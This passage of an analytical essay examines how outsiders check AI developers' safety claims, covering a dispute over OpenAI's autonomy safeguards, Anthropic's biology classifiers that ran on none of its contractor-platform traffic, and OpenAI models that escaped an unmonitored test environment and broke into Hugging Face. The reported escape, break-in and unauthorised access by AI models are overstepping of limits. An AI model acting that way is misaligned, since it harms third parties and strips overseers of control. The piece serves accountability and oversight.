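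OpenAI's argument about autonomy seems weaker than its argument about wording. The company admitted that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy, yet it left safeguards out because the model hadn't demonstrated it. When OpenAI was unsure about the model's cyber ability, by contrast, it assumed the worst and applied safeguards. The Midas Project pointed out that OpenAI's previous, less advanced model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. This makes the different treatment harder to defend, though it doesn't prove that GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy.

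California's Attorney General would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Nolan (2026) returned to the complaint in July, in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*, and mentioned no ruling or penalty. A dated internal document showing how OpenAI's staff understood the clause before they tested the model might easily settle the dispute. Without one, outsiders can't tell whether the system card recorded an old interpretation or introduced a convenient new one.

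OpenAI could also have avoided the problem by clarifying the sentence before the release. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 lets a company choose its own safety plan and change it as needed. The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* presents the case as part of a pattern in which companies set aside safety commitments that conflict with releasing a model. The Codex case supports that claim only if OpenAI's reading of its framework is wrong.

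### The classifiers that didn't run

In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic described classifiers that check what users type and what its more capable models write, and block help with biological weapons in real time. The report said Anthropic exempted some users with a legitimate need, mainly those at a life sciences company, which had up to 10,000 exemptions, and government users with security clearances. Anthropic's August report showed that this account was badly incomplete.

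| What Anthropic wrote in February | What it disclosed in August |
|---|---|
| Other exemptions covered "a few hundred total users" | Roughly 50,000 people had used the models without the classifiers, through platforms where contractors converse with models and rate their answers |
| Anthropic vetted exempt users manually | Outside vendors vetted the contractors, and many couldn't have screened out even attackers with basic training |
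| The classifiers monitored inputs and outputs in real time | From May 2025 to April 2026, they ran on none of the traffic through these platforms, about 133 million exchanges |

Anthropic produced this evidence itself. The Next Web reports that a setting meant for internal use had switched off both blocking and record-keeping, so the company had to go back to the raw transcripts. It used Claude Sonnet 5 to search every message people had sent and flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams accounted for 757 of them. All but 62 of the rest came from red-teaming exercises, in which people deliberately try to get dangerous answers. Staff read those 62 and 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

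That is fairly reassuring about ordinary contractors, provided the search missed little, but less so about the red-teamers. A clean sample of 30 from the 378 flagged red-teaming transcripts can't rule out, with 95% confidence, that about 30 of them were cause for concern. Anthropic also acknowledged that, before April 2026, an attacker could probably have got a job with one of its vendors, and that a red-teaming role would have been enough. A malicious red-teamer's questions might look just like the assigned work.

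Anthropic thinks the gap is very unlikely to have raised real-world risk, partly because most conversations were short. That reason depends on an assumption from February that a non-expert would need dozens of answers over weeks or months. The company admitted then that it had no confident view on whether briefer help could be enough. thezvi thinks a single interaction could substantially help someone stuck on a particular problem. A contractor could also have held many short conversations, since the average was about 2,700 exchanges per person.

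Anthropic issued a public correction in which it raised its rating of February's risk and admitted that it "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". It also wrote that the discovery made it more likely that other unknown gaps of this kind exist. The correction came four months after the gap closed, and until then anyone relying on the February report had a false description of the safeguards.

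Anthropic's existing outside checks were unlikely to find the gap. The company paid hackers up to $45,000 for each new general method of getting past the classifiers, and more than 100 took part each month, but they were attacking classifiers that were switched on. METR reviewed only the February report's section on automated research. Even a reviewer of the biology section could have asked who was exempt and received an honest but wrong answer. GovAI had observed that Risk Reports "still largely rely on self-reporting", and in this case Anthropic didn't know the fact it needed to report.

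A test of coverage would have had a better chance of exposing the gap, perhaps as early as May 2025. An auditor could send one question that the classifiers should block through every route by which people reach the model, and see which routes return an answer. Getting a complete list of routes is the hard part. The auditor would have to build it from records of computing use or vendor contracts, because a list based on the February report would have left out the contractor platforms.

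In April 2026, a tip from someone outside Anthropic helped expose a different failure on the same platforms. The company confirmed that a few contractors had obtained a key to models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, these models included Mythos Preview without its biological classifiers. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, but the route had been open for several weeks.

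### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol, its newest model in July 2026, as High in cybersecurity, one level below Critical. The difference affects testing as well as release, because OpenAI requires safeguards for a model that reaches Critical "during development, irrespective of deployment plans". It had also pledged to "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI had therefore recognised in writing that a model could be dangerous before release.

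That month, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model escaped an internal test environment and broke into Hugging Face. Several safety advocates told Nolan that the models appeared to meet the definition of Critical. Johnston agreed on a plain reading, but he saw room for dispute because the definition refers to flaws "of all severity levels" and it wasn't clear that the flaws involved in the breach were severe enough. OpenAI didn't answer specific questions about the rating and promised a technical report instead.

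OpenAI's August announcement that Astra might have reached the Critical threshold doesn't settle the matter, because Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) attributes the breach to another unreleased model.

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to assess how the agents had behaved. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that their analysis was 91 pages long, while OpenAI's report, published the same day in August, was 37. The commentary *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem* notes that OpenAI's report, unlike METR's, quotes essentially none of the agents' reasoning, so METR and Redwood must have had access to at least some of it.

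However, OpenAI asked the outside researchers to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company had missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. Signs from weeks earlier would fall outside that period. The researchers could therefore check what the agents did during the critical days, but the public depends on OpenAI's own account for much of what the company had overlooked beforehand. OpenAI (2026) also says the security company CrowdStrike helped validate its understanding of what the models did on OpenAI's network and Hugging Face's.

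According to Constantin, OpenAI admitted that nobody had been monitoring the model that escaped. When OpenAI ran its automatic review system on records from the incident, it found that the system would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. As with Anthropic's classifiers, the developer had a useful safeguard that wasn't running where it was needed. CyberScoop quotes OpenAI's finding that models' tendency to attack infrastructure "can drop over 100x" with the instructions and software of the public ChatGPT. Test results for the public product were therefore poor evidence about the risk of OpenAI's internal tests.

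OpenAI has since made a new form of monitoring mandatory for its most capable training runs, even though this takes roughly 20% more computing. It also paused some work on frontier models and raised the security standards for its training and test environments, which OpenAI says caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

The monitoring requirement is the clearest change to OpenAI's stated criteria. The company was still rewriting its Preparedness Framework in August, so readers couldn't yet compare the old thresholds with the new ones. None of these changes settles the advocates' question of whether the July models had reached the Critical threshold.

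### Employees as a source of challenge

The people most likely to notice an ignored warning or a missing filter usually work for the developer, and SB 53 protects some of them. A frontier developer may not use a contract to stop covered employees from reporting a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk or a violation of the Act, or retaliate against them for doing so. Employees need reasonable cause to believe the danger or violation exists, and may report it to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a superior or a colleague with the authority to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and give employees who use it monthly updates.

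The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A safety researcher who knew that OpenAI had adopted its reading of the autonomy clause at the last minute would probably qualify. A vendor's contractor who noticed that Anthropic's models never blocked a question probably wouldn't, although contractors were best placed to notice that gap. SB 53 also doesn't list journalists or the public among the people an employee may tell.

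Some employees object to the whole enterprise rather than a particular violation. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned publicly in September. He fears that Anthropic and OpenAI are "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives" (Associated Press, 2026). His resignation shows the public that someone with inside knowledge finds the risk unacceptable. But it gives an auditor little to check, and Anthropic could disagree with him without correcting anything it had published.

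Anthropic revealed some internal disagreement in its August Risk Report through a review by an instance of Mythos 5. It gave the model access to internal messages, documents and code, and had it check whether a draft of the report misrepresented or omitted what the company knew. The review described the decision to raise the misalignment rating as "genuinely contested inside the company", with senior people on both sides. It also found one section "more reassuring than the full record supports".

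Anthropic published these criticisms and called them fair, but said it would have needed more time to address the first two in more detail. A Claude model's review of Anthropic's claims about Claude models isn't independent, and this one took 24 minutes. It was still useful because readers could otherwise have mistaken the rating for a consensus.

### Official inquiries

Officials can demand documents that a watchdog group can't get. In August, 15 state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI asking for more details about the Hugging Face breach, and Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena. The EU's AI Office also sent requests for information. In September, Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the breach, as Axios reported in *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach*.

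Anthropic faced questions in the House of Representatives about its models' unauthorised access to three organisations. After the company replied on 24 August, the Office of Rep. Casar listed questions it considered only partly answered, including which models, tests and period the company's review of 141,006 test runs had covered, and whether Anthropic could now affirm that the three incidents were the only ones. These are good questions, because later evidence could refute an unqualified "yes" to the second.

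The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, is conducting a wider inquiry. An FTC official confirmed on 30 September that it covered Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers, according to Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI*. Axios' *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* reports that the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, so the disclosure can't have prompted it.

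The FTC can act against deceptive business practices, so it has a reason to look for false claims. If a developer promised that a filter checks every request, the FTC could compare that promise with the filter's logs. A promise to take safety seriously would be much harder to disprove. An inquiry alone doesn't show that a developer broke the law or misjudged a risk.

### False claims and bad outcomes

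The challenge to Anthropic's February report had the clearest result of these, because the company had published a number, and "a few hundred" can't be reconciled with 50,000. The Codex complaint also relied on a specific commitment, but the two sides disagree about what it means. The argument over whether the July models were Critical relies on a written definition, but its meaning is disputed too. Coxon's objection is about how much risk is acceptable, so no discovery about a filter or a test would settle it.

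A bad outcome can make an earlier judgment look worse than it was. Suppose the developer of the hypothetical biology model estimates 0.01 catastrophes a year, and outsiders think there is a 10% chance that the true figure is 0.1. If a catastrophe happens within a year, they should raise that 10% to just over 50%. They then have a strong reason to doubt the estimate, but the developer is still almost as likely to have been right and unlucky. The calculation also doesn't show whether the developer had good reasons for its estimate when it made the decision.

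It is fairer to judge a developer by what it knew at the time or could easily have found out. The missed warning signs and lack of monitoring are therefore better grounds for criticizing OpenAI than the breach itself. One test question on the contractor platforms could have shown Anthropic that the classifiers weren't running.

The same rule works in OpenAI's favor on one point. Johnston argued in July that the model behind the Hugging Face breach "clearly has long-range autonomy", and asked where the misalignment safeguards were. That is a fair question about the July models, but their autonomy isn't evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had the same ability five months earlier. The February complaint has to be judged on what OpenAI knew and had written by then.

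A lack of harm can also mislead people about whether a developer's justification was accurate. Anthropic found no clear misuse in its review of the unfiltered platforms, but its description of the safeguards was wrong when it was published.
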